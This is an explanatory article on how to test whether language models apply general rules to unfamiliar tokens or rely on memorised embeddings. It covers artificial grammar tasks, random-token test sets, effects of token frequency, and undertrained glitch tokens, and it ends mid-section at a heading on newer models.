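# Structural and conditional in-context learning: how to tell whether a language model applies a general rule or depends on memorised tokens

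## How a language model can answer from its prompt or from its memory

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to carry out a task using information in its prompt, the text it receives as input, without changing the numbers it learned in training. For example, if a prompt pairs a few made-up names with colours, a model can often give the right colour when one of the names appears again. It may use a procedure that works for any name, which researchers call structural in-context learning. Or it may use one that works only when the model already has information about the name from training, which they call conditional in-context learning. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) drew this distinction after others had found that capable models fail on words that were rare or absent in training, sometimes even when the task is only to repeat the word. On ordinary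 text the two procedures mostly give the same answers, so they are hard to tell apart. To see where they differ, one needs to know how a model takes in and produces words.

### From tokens to vectors and back

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a symbol. Common words usually have their own token, while unusual words are split into pieces. The model receives each token only as its number in the vocabulary, which doesn't encode spelling or sound. For example, the number for "hour" doesn't indicate that the word begins with an h or that the h is silent.

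The model then looks the number up in a table with one row per token. Each row is the token's embedding, a vector of perhaps 64 numbers in a small experimental model and several thousand in a large one. The rows start with random values. During training, the model predicts tokens in a great deal of text, and after each batch of predictions the training algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights (all its adjustable numbers, including the embeddings) to reduce the error.

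To turn its final vector h back into a token, the model uses a second table, the unembedding, which also holds one vector per token. The score of token i is the dot product zᵢ = wᵢ · h, where wᵢ is the token's unembedding vector. Its probability is p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Many models use a single table for both jobs, which is called weight tying and saves space. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 70 million parameters in which two separate tables make up over 73 per cent of the total. At 2.8 billion parameters the share is about 9 per cent, and larger models tend to keep the tables separate. Qwen3 models, for example, have tied tables up to 4 billion parameters and separate tables from 8 billion.

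A tied vector serves as both a token's input vector and its output vector, but it is closer to the output vector an untied model would learn. Lopardo and colleagues compared tied and untied versions of the same one-billion-parameter model. After the best linear alignment, the tied vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied output vectors and 0.53 with the untied input vectors. Tying matters when testing a model on new tokens, because putting random numbers in a token's row changes both how the token enters the model and how the model scores it as a possible answer. With separate tables, a tester can change one without changing the other.

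### How the surrounding text gets in

A token's embedding is the same wherever the token occurs. Context enters in the layers between the two tables, mainly through attention. At each position i, an attention layer computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ from the current vector. It compares the query with the keys kⱼ at positions j, turns the matches into weights aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ), and adds the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ, to the vector already at position i. Models that generate text from left to right use only the position itself and earlier ones, while BERT-type models, which learn by filling in blanked-out words, also use later ones.

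Two such layers are enough to copy an answer out of the prompt. Suppose the prompt contains an item x followed by a label, and x appears again at the end. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, traces how a small trained network copies the label. The first layer writes the content of x into a spare part of the vector at the label's position. In the second layer, the query from the final x matches that content, so the layer puts most of its weight on the label and copies the label's content to the end, where the network can output it. Researchers call this mechanism an induction head.

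The recipe does not depend on any particular token. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, describe this as a symmetry. If one relabels the whole vocabulary consistently, so that a prompt of the form "a b … a" becomes "u v … u", the same mechanism returns v instead of b. This is true of the ideal recipe, but one has to measure whether a particular trained model carries it out equally well for every possible vector.

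### Two sources for one answer

Most text uses "green" as an adjective, and a model is likely to have memorised it as one. In the sentence "The child sat on the main green", an example from Anand and colleagues, it is a noun, which we can tell because it follows "the main" and no other noun comes after it. A model must use these surrounding words to classify "green" correctly, because its stored associations would give "adjective". In "the green door", both methods give "adjective", so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used.

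In-weights learning means answering from associations stored in the model's weights. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, contrasted it with in-context learning and found a way to measure the two separately. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on sequences of eight handwritten characters with their labels, followed by one more character whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so memorising the labels would help, but many sequences also included the correct label among the eight examples.

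The in-context test used characters that had never appeared in training and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 afresh for each sequence, so only the context could help. Guessing between the two labels is correct half the time. The in-weights test used characters from training but left the queried character out of the context, so only memory could help. Guessing is correct about 1 time in 1,600.

Embeddings are part of a model's memory. They are weights learned in training, and the model looks them up before any attention layer runs. Anand and colleagues describe them as "purely in-weight representations", to which attention then adds. So even when a model appears to be working out an answer from the prompt, the vectors it works on already contain information from training.

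### What an embedding already holds

To find out what a model's internal vectors contain, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes those vectors as input, while keeping the model fixed. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight, adds up the results and outputs, say, "noun" if the total exceeds a threshold. Such a simple classifier can compute little on its own, so when it succeeds, the information was probably already in the vector in an accessible form.

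Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, trained such a probe to tell words that begin with a vowel sound from words that begin with a consonant sound, using only the embeddings of a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. Because English spelling usually indicates the first sound, they trained on roughly 9,000 tokens per model for which spelling and sound agree, and tested on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". The probe got 41 of 41 exceptions right for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma. The embeddings therefore record how a word begins when spoken, even though the models learned from text and their tokens do not expose spelling or sound.

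A model's embeddings can also store a word's grammatical category. In a small model that Anand and colleagues trained on artificial sentences, a linear probe on the embeddings separated nouns from adjectives almost perfectly. They also probed BERT-type models at layer 0 (the embeddings) and layer 7. A probe on layer 0 can use only memory, while one on layer 7 can also use context, so the difference between their scores roughly measures what context contributes.

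A high probe score doesn't show that a model uses the information the probe found, so Kim and Lee tested this by intervention. They drew 500 artificial vectors from the same statistical distribution as real embeddings, set the component that encodes the initial sound to a chosen value, and put each vector in the embedding row of a reserved token that had never occurred in training. As they moved the value from the consonant end to the vowel end, all three models went from preferring "a" before the token to preferring "an". The models could not have remembered which article goes with a token they had never seen, so the rule is general in this respect. But the artificial vectors resembled trained ones, and the experimenters had supplied the sound feature. The experiment shows that the models apply a rule to learned information, but not what they do with a vector that carries none.

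### Common tokens and rare ones

How much a token's embedding holds depends on how often training has adjusted it, and some tokens appear much more often than others. Words such as "the" appear in almost every sentence, while most names and technical terms appear only in text about their subject. Token frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, which says that a token's frequency is proportional to 1/rᵅ, where r is its frequency rank and α is the skew. Chan and colleagues put α at approximately 1 for many natural languages. At that value, the ten-thousandth most common token is one ten-thousandth as frequent as the most common.

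Researchers call the most frequent tokens the head of the distribution and the least frequent the tail. Anand and colleagues usually define these as the top and bottom 10 per cent of the vocabulary. In a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens with α = 1, the head accounts for about 76 per cent of all occurrences and the tail for about 1 per cent. If α rises to 1.5, the head accounts for 98 per cent and the tail for about 0.04 per cent. Average accuracy on ordinary text therefore mostly measures accuracy on the head, and a model could fail on every tail token with almost no drop in its score.

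Frequency in the training data also affects whether a model learns to answer from its memory or its prompt. When Chan and colleagues trained models on skewed data, the models memorised the labels of the most common characters, but their in-weights score on rare characters stayed at chance for every skew tried. At a skew of about 1, a single model was good at both recalling common labels and reading new ones from the context.

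Musat and colleagues have since derived why the two routes compete in a two-layer transformer that has to complete a pair of tokens given earlier in the prompt. Common tokens have a usual partner, as "Turing" often follows "Alan", and rare tokens have none. The network memorises the usual pairs first. The training signal for the in-context route then shrinks to about r + (1 − r)v of its former strength, where r is the share of queries about rare tokens and v is the share of common-token queries for which the prompt gives an unusual partner, such as "Baker" in a text about the mathematician Alan Baker. If r and v are both one tenth, about 19 per cent of the signal remains. This remainder comes from rare tokens and unusual pairings, because memory already answers the other queries correctly and leaves no error to learn from. The derivation assumes fixed embeddings at right angles to one another,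 so it does not cover how training changes the embeddings.

### The wug and the slug

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with children long before language models existed. A child who says "witches" may know how English forms plurals or may have memorised that one word. Berko, in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958), avoided this problem by using invented words. Children aged four to seven saw a picture of a bird-like creature and heard that it was a wug. They then saw a picture of two and had to finish the sentence "There are two …". Although no child could have heard the plural before, 91 per cent answered "wugs".

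The same share, 91 per cent, gave "glasses" as the plural of the real word "glass". But when the creature was a "tass", only 36 per cent said "tasses", and most of the children repeated "tass". They knew the word "glasses" but could not add its ending to a new word of the same shape. If Berko had tested only real words, she would have credited the children with a rule that most of them lacked. A child could also get "wugs" right knowing only that some s-like ending is due, because English does not allow an s sound straight after a g, so the child will automatically produce the correct sound, z. After "kra", where English permits either sound, the share who gave the right ending fell to 79 per cent.

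*Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) uses a variation of the wug test to criticise how others had scored language models on sentence interpretation. Suppose the card had shown a slug. A child who answers "slugs" has given the correct form, but the answer is no evidence of a rule, because the child may have heard "slugs" before and be remembering it, which is impossible with "wugs".

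Experimenters still test models with invented words. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025), for example, describes a plural test that uses thirty of them with both people and models. An invented word is less new to a model than to a child, though, because the tokenizer usually splits it into pieces that each have a trained embedding. Real words are even less new. The model that Kim and colleagues examined was trained on a trillion tokens of English, in which the everyday nouns of a typical test item almost certainly appeared many times, in every grammatical position. If such a model answers correctly about familiar words, that may not show that it can handle words it has never met.

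## Defining the claim and building the test sets

Anand and colleagues define structural in-context learning as a model's ability to complete a task when the embeddings of one or more prompt tokens are replaced with random vectors. This tests whether the model can handle words absent from its training data. They write the model's prediction as P(y | p₁, …, pₙ; z₁, …, zₙ), the probability of an answer y given the n positions in the prompt and the embeddings of the n tokens in them. The tester replaces zᵢ with a random vector at each chosen position. The prompt keeps its length and order, so the model can still use the token's position and context, but nothing that training stored in the token's own embedding. Completing the task with ordinary embeddings is called conditional in-context learning, which is what earlier researchers usually measured.

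### Two definitions of conditional in-context learning

Anand and colleagues also use the two terms to name strategies. A conditional strategy is sensitive to the content of every token in the prompt, while a structural strategy is unaffected by the embedding of one or more tokens. No strategy can be both, but under the test-based definition a model can easily show both kinds of learning, because a model that succeeds with random vectors will usually succeed with ordinary ones too.

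A correct answer to an unmodified prompt does not show how the model reached it. Suppose a model treats "dog" as a noun in "The dog is happy". It may have memorised that "dog" is a noun, it may have inferred this from the word order by a procedure that only works properly on familiar vectors, or it may follow the word order whatever the vectors are. The model passes the test for conditional in-context learning in all three cases, so despite the test's name, a pass does not show that the model used the context. A tester needs other items to tell the three explanations apart.

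A procedure could follow word order and still need familiar vectors, because attention works by matching vectors and training adapts it to the vectors used in training. In the small model that Anand and colleagues trained, for example, the embeddings ended up far from where random vectors lie. An attention layer that has adapted to trained embeddings may pick out and copy familiar words reliably but go wrong on a vector from a different region.

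Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) had already noted in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that the line between in-context and in-weights learning is often blurred. A model that reads the prompt may rely partly on stored information, and an answer that looks memorised may come from crude copying from the prompt. For example, their own in-context test gave characters new labels in each prompt, as Chan and colleagues did, but the model had seen these characters in training. Anand and colleagues class this as a test of conditional in-context learning, because a model could pass it with a procedure that works only on characters it knows.

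Neither definition sets a threshold score, so a model's score after replacement needs to be compared with both the score expected from guessing and the model's score before replacement. If a model falls from 95 per cent to 70 per cent where guessing gives 50, its procedure depends partly on the embeddings, and calling it simply "structural" or "conditional" would hide that.

### Which tokens a result covers

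A result holds only for the positions where the tester replaced tokens. In their abstract, Anand and colleagues describe structural in-context learning more broadly, as in-context learning "on arbitrary novel tokens", but a single experiment usually tests a narrower claim.

In one test, for example, language models had to complete this syllogism: "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are …". In the ordinary version, X, Y and Z are letters of the alphabet. In the structural version, an unseen token replaces X, while Y and Z are still letters. A model that succeeds can reason about an unfamiliar X, but it might still fail if Y, which links the two premises, were also unfamiliar. The model also never has to write an unfamiliar token, because the correct answer is Z.

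They score the model by comparing the probability it gives to Z with the probability it gives to Y. Y is a good choice of wrong answer because it followed "All X are" earlier in the prompt, so a model that only repeats what came after X last time will pick it. But a model could get Z without applying the rule, because Z is the last letter before the conclusion. Reversing the premises in half the items would expose a model that only repeats the latest letter.

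Some tasks have no structural solution. The choice between "a" and "an", for example, depends on how the next word sounds, so it has no right answer once a random vector has replaced the embedding that records that sound. The in-weights test that Chan and colleagues used also lacks a structural solution, because the queried character does not appear among the labelled examples. We could learn nothing about the model from a low score on such tasks after replacement. One can check a task by hand before running the test, by replacing the word with an arbitrary symbol and seeing whether the rest of the prompt still determines the answer. According to Anand and colleagues, several basic tasks in grammar and logic pass this check, including telling nouns from adjectives.

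### A grammar task with a known rule

In natural text it is hard to list all the clues that a model might use. Anand and colleagues therefore made up a small language with nouns, adjectives and the word "is". Each item consists of a three-word sequence, a query and a three-word response, and a small BERT-type model has to fill in the three blanks of the response. The sequence follows one of two templates:

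- noun, "is", adjective: "dog is happy"
- "is", adjective, noun: "is happy dog"

The query repeats either the noun or the adjective. If it is the noun, the correct response is adjective, noun, noun, so after "dog is happy" and the query "dog", the model should write "happy dog dog". If it is the adjective, the correct response is the adjective three times, so after the same sequence and the query "happy", the model should write "happy happy happy".

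With only one template, a model could learn that the noun is always in a certain position. Using two templates makes this heuristic fail. A model that treats the third word as the noun will answer "is happy dog" correctly, but in "dog is happy" it will treat "happy" as the noun and "dog" as the adjective, so it will respond to the query "dog" with "dog dog dog". The query alone doesn't determine the response either, since "dog is sad" with the query "dog" calls for "sad dog dog". The adjective comes straight after "is" in both templates, so a model that uses this fact can answer every item without having learned anything about the nouns and adjectives.

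Anand and colleagues intended the model to classify the query as a noun or an adjective and then copy words in the right order, but the model can produce the same responses with a shorter rule, which is to write the adjective that follows "is" and then the query twice. Because a model can do the task perfectly without classifying the query, success is better evidence of a general copying rule than of grammatical knowledge.

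Only the first blank distinguishes a model that reads the word order from one that relies on memory. A model that has learned to repeat the query and guesses between the two words for the first blank will fill in 83 per cent of the blanks correctly but get only half of the complete responses right. A tester should therefore score the first blank alone or require the whole response to be correct.

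If every word belonged to only one class, a model could score perfectly from memory without using the context. Anand and colleagues therefore let a share ε of the words serve as both nouns and adjectives, as "green" does in English. A model that relies on its memory of the query will be right about the unambiguous words and about half of the ambiguous ones, so its maximum accuracy is (1 − ε) + ε/2 = 1 − ε/2. They mostly set ε to 0.10, which limits such a model to 95 per cent, while a model that uses the word order can reach 100. When ε was zero, no in-context solution emerged.

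The advantage of reading the context may be smaller than these five points, because a model could also look up the other word in its memory. If "green" is ambiguous but "happy" is always an adjective, "green" must be the noun. A model relying on memory then has to guess only when both words are ambiguous. If ambiguous words are as common as others and the task draws the two words independently, that is a share ε² of the items, and the ceiling rises to 1 − ε²/2, or 99.5 per cent.

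The ambiguous words are needed only during training, so Anand and colleagues leave them out of the test items. A model can then score perfectly on ordinary items using either memory or context, which makes the comparison fair. Every test item also pairs a noun and an adjective that the model has not seen together, so it cannot have memorised the whole item.

### Familiar, rare, switched and random words

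Anand and colleagues built five test sets from the same templates. The head set uses words that are common in the training data, and might include "dog is happy". The tail set uses rare words in sentences of the same form, such as "stoat is wry". Rare words fall between common words, which appear often in training, and random vectors, which never appear, so scores on the tail set need careful interpretation.

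In the head and tail switch sets, the nouns and adjectives trade places, so "dog is happy" becomes "happy is dog". If the query is "happy", a model that follows the word order will write "dog happy happy", while one that relies on having memorised "happy" as an adjective will write "happy happy happy". If the query is "dog", the answers will be "dog dog dog" and "happy dog dog" respectively. The response to either query therefore shows whether the model followed word order or memory.

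The random-token set goes further by replacing the noun and the adjective with randomly initialised vectors, r₁ and r₂, which the model cannot have memorised. The sequence becomes "r₁ is r₂", and the correct response to the query r₁ is "r₂ r₁ r₁". The tester has to use the same vector for r₁ in the sequence and in the query, because otherwise the model could not tell which word the query repeats.

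The word "is" must keep its learned embedding, because the correct response would otherwise be ambiguous. Suppose all three words were random, as in "r₁ r₂ r₃", and the query were r₃. If r₂ stands for "is", then r₃ is the adjective and the response should be "r₃ r₃ r₃". If r₁ stands for "is", then r₃ is the noun and the response should be "r₂ r₃ r₃". So even a perfect score on this set would show a rule that works for any noun and adjective but still depends on recognising "is".

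Anand and colleagues built an English version of the same five sets for BERT-type models trained on books and Wikipedia. It uses the template "The [noun] is [adjective]", with the 1,500 most common and the 1,500 least common nouns and adjectives in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with grammatical labels. They counted a word as a noun or an adjective if it had that role in more than 80 per cent of its occurrences there. They estimated frequency from the treebank rather than the models' training text, so some of their rare words may have been less rare for the models. They trained a probe on ordinary labelled sentences and used it to determine whether the model represents each word as a noun or an adjective, instead of asking the model for a response.

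The English switch set is harder to interpret than the artificial one. "The happy is dog" is not good English, and a reader could reasonably say that "dog" is still a noun. In the artificial language, any word after "is" is an adjective by definition, so only one of the two responses is correct. The English random-token set doesn't have this problem. It is close to the wug test, and Anand and colleagues compare it to the sentence "the gluck is wug", where readers can easily tell that "gluck" is the noun. A random vector is even newer to a model than the written word "wug".

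### What each strategy would answer

The table gives the responses that three strategies would produce in the artificial language. The memory column assumes the model takes each word's class from its embedding and ignores word order. The conditional column assumes the model follows word order, using a procedure that needs trained vectors.

| Test set | Sequence and query | Memory | Conditional strategy | Structural strategy |
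|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | dog is happy; dog | happy dog dog | happy dog dog | happy dog dog |
| Tail | stoat is wry; stoat | wry stoat stoat if it has learned the classes, otherwise a guess | wry stoat stoat if the vectors are trained well enough | wry stoat stoat |
| Head switch | happy is dog; happy | happy happy happy | dog happy happy | dog happy happy |
| Tail switch | wry is stoat; wry | wry wry wry if it has learned the classes, otherwise a guess | stoat wry wry if the vectors are trained well enough | stoat wry wry |
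| Random token | r₁ is r₂; r₁ | a guess between r₂ r₁ r₁ and r₁ r₁ r₁ | unreliable | r₂ r₁ r₁ |

The head set tests whether the model can do the task, but not which strategy it uses. A model that fails on common words in their usual places has not learned the task, so its other scores mean little.

The head switch set distinguishes reliance on memory from both ways of following the word order. If the answer from context counts as correct, a model that relies on memory scores close to zero, well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A score that low shows that the model consistently prefers what it remembers. A score near 50 per cent is ambiguous, because the model may be guessing, or it may follow memory for some words and context for others. Scoring each word separately can show which is happening.

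The tester needs the random-token set to tell a conditional strategy from a structural one. A model that follows the word order in "happy is dog" but fails on "r₁ is r₂" can use context only for words it knows. A model that relies on memory would also fail on random tokens, so the tester needs the switch set as well, to show that the model uses context at all.

A model can also use more than one strategy. If it fails on the head switch set but succeeds on the random-token set, it has a general rule that it applies to unfamiliar words, but it relies on memorised information for words it knows. This is a sensible way to handle language, and Anand and colleagues set out to produce such models. A tester who used only the head switch set would wrongly conclude that the model had no general rule.

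The prediction for conditional strategies is also less certain than the other two. "Sensitive to the content of all tokens" covers many procedures, including one that weighs a word's usual class against its position in the sentence. A model using that procedure might follow either one on "happy is dog", depending on how strongly it associates "happy" with adjectives.

### Choosing the random vectors

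A random vector must be drawn from some distribution, and the choice of distribution affects what the test shows. Anand and colleagues normally use the distribution from which the embeddings were initialised before training. They point out that a structural strategy does not use stored information about words but still makes some assumptions about the vectors. The network has to compare, distinguish and copy vectors, which it can do only if their lengths and angles are roughly those it is built for.

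The angle between two random vectors depends on the distribution their entries are drawn from. In 64 dimensions, the size of the small model's embeddings, two vectors with random entries centred on zero are usually almost at right angles, so r₁ and r₂ are easy to tell apart. Anand and colleagues also tried entries spread evenly between 0 and 1, which give a cosine similarity of about 0.75 because they are all positive, and entries from a normal distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 5, which give about 0.5. Even the models they had specially trained to handle random vectors did not work well on every such distribution. A claim of structural in-context learning should therefore name the distribution, and failure on an unusual one is weak evidence against a general rule.

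A freshly drawn vector also differs from the embedding of a token that was in the vocabulary during training but never appeared in the text. Training can still change that token's vector, and *To See the Unseen* (2026) traces some failures on unseen tokens to their vectors collapsing together.

In the grammar task the model also has to write the new tokens, since the correct response to "r₁ is r₂" consists of them. Because the small model has tied weights, it could find the right word in the prompt and still fail to produce it. The English test avoids this problem because the probe only has to choose between "noun" and "adjective". If a model did well on the English test and badly on the grammar task, one likely explanation would be that it has trouble writing new tokens.

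### Labels in place of grammar

Anand and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second task, which they adapted from the character-and-label experiment of Chan and colleagues. They replaced the images with 1,600 tokens whose embeddings the model learns in training. Each token has its own label but gets a different one with a small probability, such as 0.05, which adds ambiguity as in the grammar task. Each prompt still has eight labelled examples and a query. In most training prompts, the queried token and one other token each appear three times with their labels, so repeating the most common label isn't enough. The model is a small GPT-2-type network that reads from left to right, so the task also checks whether the findings depend on BERT-type models.

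The in-context test again reassigns the labels 0 and 1 in each prompt to two tokens, with four examples of each token, so guessing between the labels scores 0.5. The test measures conditional in-context learning when the tokens come from training, and structural in-context learning when they are randomly initialised. The answer is always 0 or 1, so the model never has to produce an unfamiliar token. The memory test is the same as in the original experiment.

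A model that has only memorised labels will score about 0.5 here, because what it memorised about a token favours neither 0 nor 1. On a switch set the same model would score near zero, because the labels it memorised are wrong there. Scores on the two kinds of test therefore aren't directly comparable.

Chan and colleagues had tested their models on new characters. This is less demanding than testing on random tokens, because a new character still consists of pen strokes, and the part of the network that processes images had learned from many other characters. Reddy came closer to random tokens by using random vectors as items and drawing new ones for the test. He also used a forerunner of the switch set, in which familiar items had different labels from those in training. But the vectors for his training items stayed fixed, so the new ones came from the same distribution. In a language model,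 training changes the embeddings, and after a while a random vector no longer resembles them. Anand and colleagues' test is therefore harder, and closer to how a real model encounters a new token.

These label tasks also show that memory and context can combine in a way that simple tests miss. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer model on prompts with two labelled characters and a query. They then tested it in four ways:

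- With new labels, 0 and 1, the model has to read the pairing from the prompt.
- With neither the queried character nor its label in the prompt, only memory can help.
- With the correct label in the prompt but next to a different character, the model can recognise the label from memory and copy it.
- With the labels of two familiar characters exchanged, context and memory give opposite answers, as in a switch set.

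At the end of training, the model scored barely above chance when the correct label was missing from the prompt, but 98.7 per cent when it appeared next to the wrong character. With exchanged labels, the model gave the remembered answer. It had stored which label belonged to which character, but could use this only to pick out a label already in the prompt. Singh and colleagues could have mistaken this for pure memory if they had used only the exchanged labels, or might have concluded that the model had memorised almost nothing if they had used only the test with the label missing.

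In the grammar task, every strategy that relies on memory has this mixed form. Even if a model has memorised that "dog" is a noun, it still has to copy the word "happy" from the prompt. The memory column of the table therefore describes a model that has memorised the class of each word and copies the words themselves from the context. When such a model fails on random tokens, it may lack only the information about their class, or it may also be unable to copy them. A simple repetition task with the same random vectors can help distinguish these cases, because it requires copying but no knowledge of nouns and adjectives.

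## What accuracy on rare tokens shows

Most tests use the same kind of text as the training data, so tokens that are rare in training are also rare in the test. Suppose each test item has one slot, filled from a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens whose frequencies follow a Zipf distribution with α = 1.5. The token of rank r fills the slot with probability 1/(H · r¹·⁵), where H, the sum of 1/r¹·⁵ over all 10,000 ranks, is about 2.592. The 1,000 most common tokens contribute 2.549 of this sum and the 1,000 least common contribute 0.0011. Dividing by H gives the shares mentioned earlier, 98.3 per cent of items for the 1,000 most common tokens and 0.04 per cent for the 1,000 least common.

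A model that failed only on the rarest tenth of tokens, and on every one of them, would therefore score 99.96 per cent. A model that handled only the most common tenth, and failed on the other 9,000 tokens, would still score 98.3 per cent. The ten most common tokens fill the slot in 77 per cent of items.

The table repeats the calculation for smaller skews. The figures follow from Zipf's law and are not measurements of any model.

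| Skew α | Items with a top-10% token | Items with a bottom-10% token | Score if the model fails only on the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 76.5% | 1.08% | 98.9% |
| 1.2 | 90.3% | 0.35% | 99.6% |
| 1.5 | 98.3% | 0.04% | 99.96% |

Each item in the artificial grammar task has a noun slot and an adjective slot. Having two slots roughly doubles the share of items that contain a rare token, but at α = 1.5 that share is still only 0.08 per cent.

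### Accuracy by frequency

The small grammar model that Anand and colleagues trained reached near-perfect accuracy on ordinary validation items within 60,000 steps in every setting. But with 10,000 tokens and ordinary training, it failed on the rarest tenth of the vocabulary at skews of 1.2 and 1.5. When they scored each tenth of the vocabulary separately at a skew of 1.5, accuracy in the tail was close to zero. Ten times as much weight decay, which pulls a model's weights towards zero during training, made little difference. The same network solved the rare items almost perfectly when Anand and colleagues periodically reset its embeddings during training, so these items are not too hard for a network of this size.

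A model could score 50 per cent by copying both words and guessing which is the adjective. This model scored near zero, so it was probably failing to write the rare words at all. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether it failed to identify which word belonged in the blank, or identified the word but couldn't produce it.

A larger vocabulary, like a higher skew, makes rare tokens rarer. At α = 1.5, an average token from the bottom tenth fills about 1 slot in 75,000 if the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, 1 in 2.4 million if it has 10,000, and 1 in 6.8 million if it has 20,000. Anand and colleagues trained models with all three sizes. With 1,000 tokens, the model no longer had the problem at a skew of 1.5, presumably because even its rarest tokens occurred fairly often. At lower skews, however, the model with the small vocabulary memorised more and used the context less. Anand and colleagues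 expect that a large enough vocabulary would lead to poor results on rare tokens at any skew.

### Why success proves less than failure

The embeddings of tail tokens fall between fully trained and random ones, because training adjusts an embedding mainly when its token occurs. A model with a rule that works for any vector should also handle tail tokens, provided that it can output them when the task requires it. Failure on tail tokens is therefore evidence that the model's procedure does not cover the whole vocabulary. Success is much weaker evidence that it does, because even a rare token may have had enough training for a procedure that works only on trained vectors.

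This happened in most of the distributions that Anand and colleagues tested. Their models still used the context for tail tokens in the switch set, as in "wry is stoat", after their accuracy on random tokens had fallen to zero. They followed word order more often for tail tokens than for head tokens, probably because they had memorised less about the tail tokens. A tester who saw only the tail-token scores would conclude that the model works out unfamiliar words from their position, and might well assume that it applies a general rule. The models with 1,000 tokens could mislead a tester in the same way, because they coped with a skew of 1.5 but also lost the ability to handle random tokens during training.

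How often a model has seen a "rare" token also depends on the amount of training text. If token frequencies followed Zipf's law exactly with α = 1, the rarest token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would still occur about 1.8 million times in a trillion tokens of text. Good results on such a token would be almost no evidence of how the model handles new ones. Real token frequencies don't follow the law exactly, though, and some tokens hardly occur in the training text at all.

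### Tokens that released models cannot repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found such tokens by accident. They were clustering the embeddings of GPT models and looking up the token nearest the centre of each cluster. The same odd strings kept appearing, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan". When they asked ChatGPT to repeat these two strings, it answered "distribute" and "182".

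They then asked a GPT-3 model to repeat each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and gave ChatGPT the few thousand that looked suspicious, in lists of 50. This left 374 problem tokens. They classed about 133 as "truly weird" because the models stalled, insulted the user or produced something unrelated. The other 241 were often pieces of familiar words. For example, ChatGPT repeated "bsite" as "website". That piece probably appeared many times in the training data inside the longer word, so this error may come from a strong memory rather than a lack of training.

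Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that the weird tokens, now called glitch tokens, had rarely appeared in training. The vocabulary came from scraped web pages, including what looked like game logs and online shop backends, while the developers chose the models' training text more carefully. A string could therefore be common enough in the scraped pages to get its own token but almost never occur in the training text. Repeating a string doesn't require knowing what it means, so a copying rule that worked for any vector would have copied these tokens too.

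Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed an automatic way to find them:

1. They set aside tokens that the tokenizer never produces from text and tokens that contain only part of a character.
2. They ranked the remaining tokens by how untrained their vectors looked.
3. They tested the top 2 per cent with repetitive prompts that make a normal token a very likely output. If the model never gave the token a probability of even 1 per cent, they counted it as confirmed.

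The ranking depends on whether the model has separate input and output tables. If it does, the input vector of a token that never occurs in the training data gets no gradient updates. If the developers also apply weight decay to embeddings, the vector gradually shrinks towards zero, and its length is then a good indicator of how little training the token has had.

With tied tables this doesn't work, because each prediction adjusts every output vector. In plain gradient descent, when the correct answer is some other token, the vector wᵢ of token i changes by −η · p(i) · h, where η is the learning rate, p(i) is the probability the model gave to token i, and h is the model's final vector. The vectors of tokens that are never the correct answer all move away from the average h, so they end up pointing in a similar direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of some tokens known to be unused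 to get a reference vector u, and compute the cosine distance 1 − (wᵢ · u)/(‖wᵢ‖ ‖u‖) for every token. A small distance suggests the token is undertrained.

They checked the method on OLMo, a model with public training data. Their indicators closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data, over ten orders of magnitude. Prompting the model with all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191, about nine in ten of which were in the top 2 per cent of the ranking.

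The table gives their counts for some of the models they examined.

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J 6B | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | 50,280 | 178 | 0.35% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.23% |
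| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 | 1.62% |

The first four have vocabularies of almost the same size but very different numbers of confirmed tokens. GPT-NeoX has only ten, and its developers built the tokenizer from the same text they used to train the model. OLMo uses that tokenizer with different training text and has 178. GPT-J uses the GPT-2 tokenizer and has three times as many confirmed tokens as GPT-2 XL, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", which Land and Bartolo did not confirm in GPT-2.

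How developers choose the last tokens of a vocabulary also matters. *MUTANT* (2025) compares two models whose tokenizers share the first 90 per cent of their vocabulary. One tokenizer fills the rest with more word pieces, and the other with sequences of several words. The model with the multi-word tokens had far fewer tokens near the reference vector.

Land and Bartolo's prompts test whether a model can produce a token, not whether it can process that token as input. For example, the marker that opens a text clearly occurred in Jamba's training, but Jamba never gave it a probability above about one in a hundred million. We would expect this of a token that a model only receives as input.

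### Newer models

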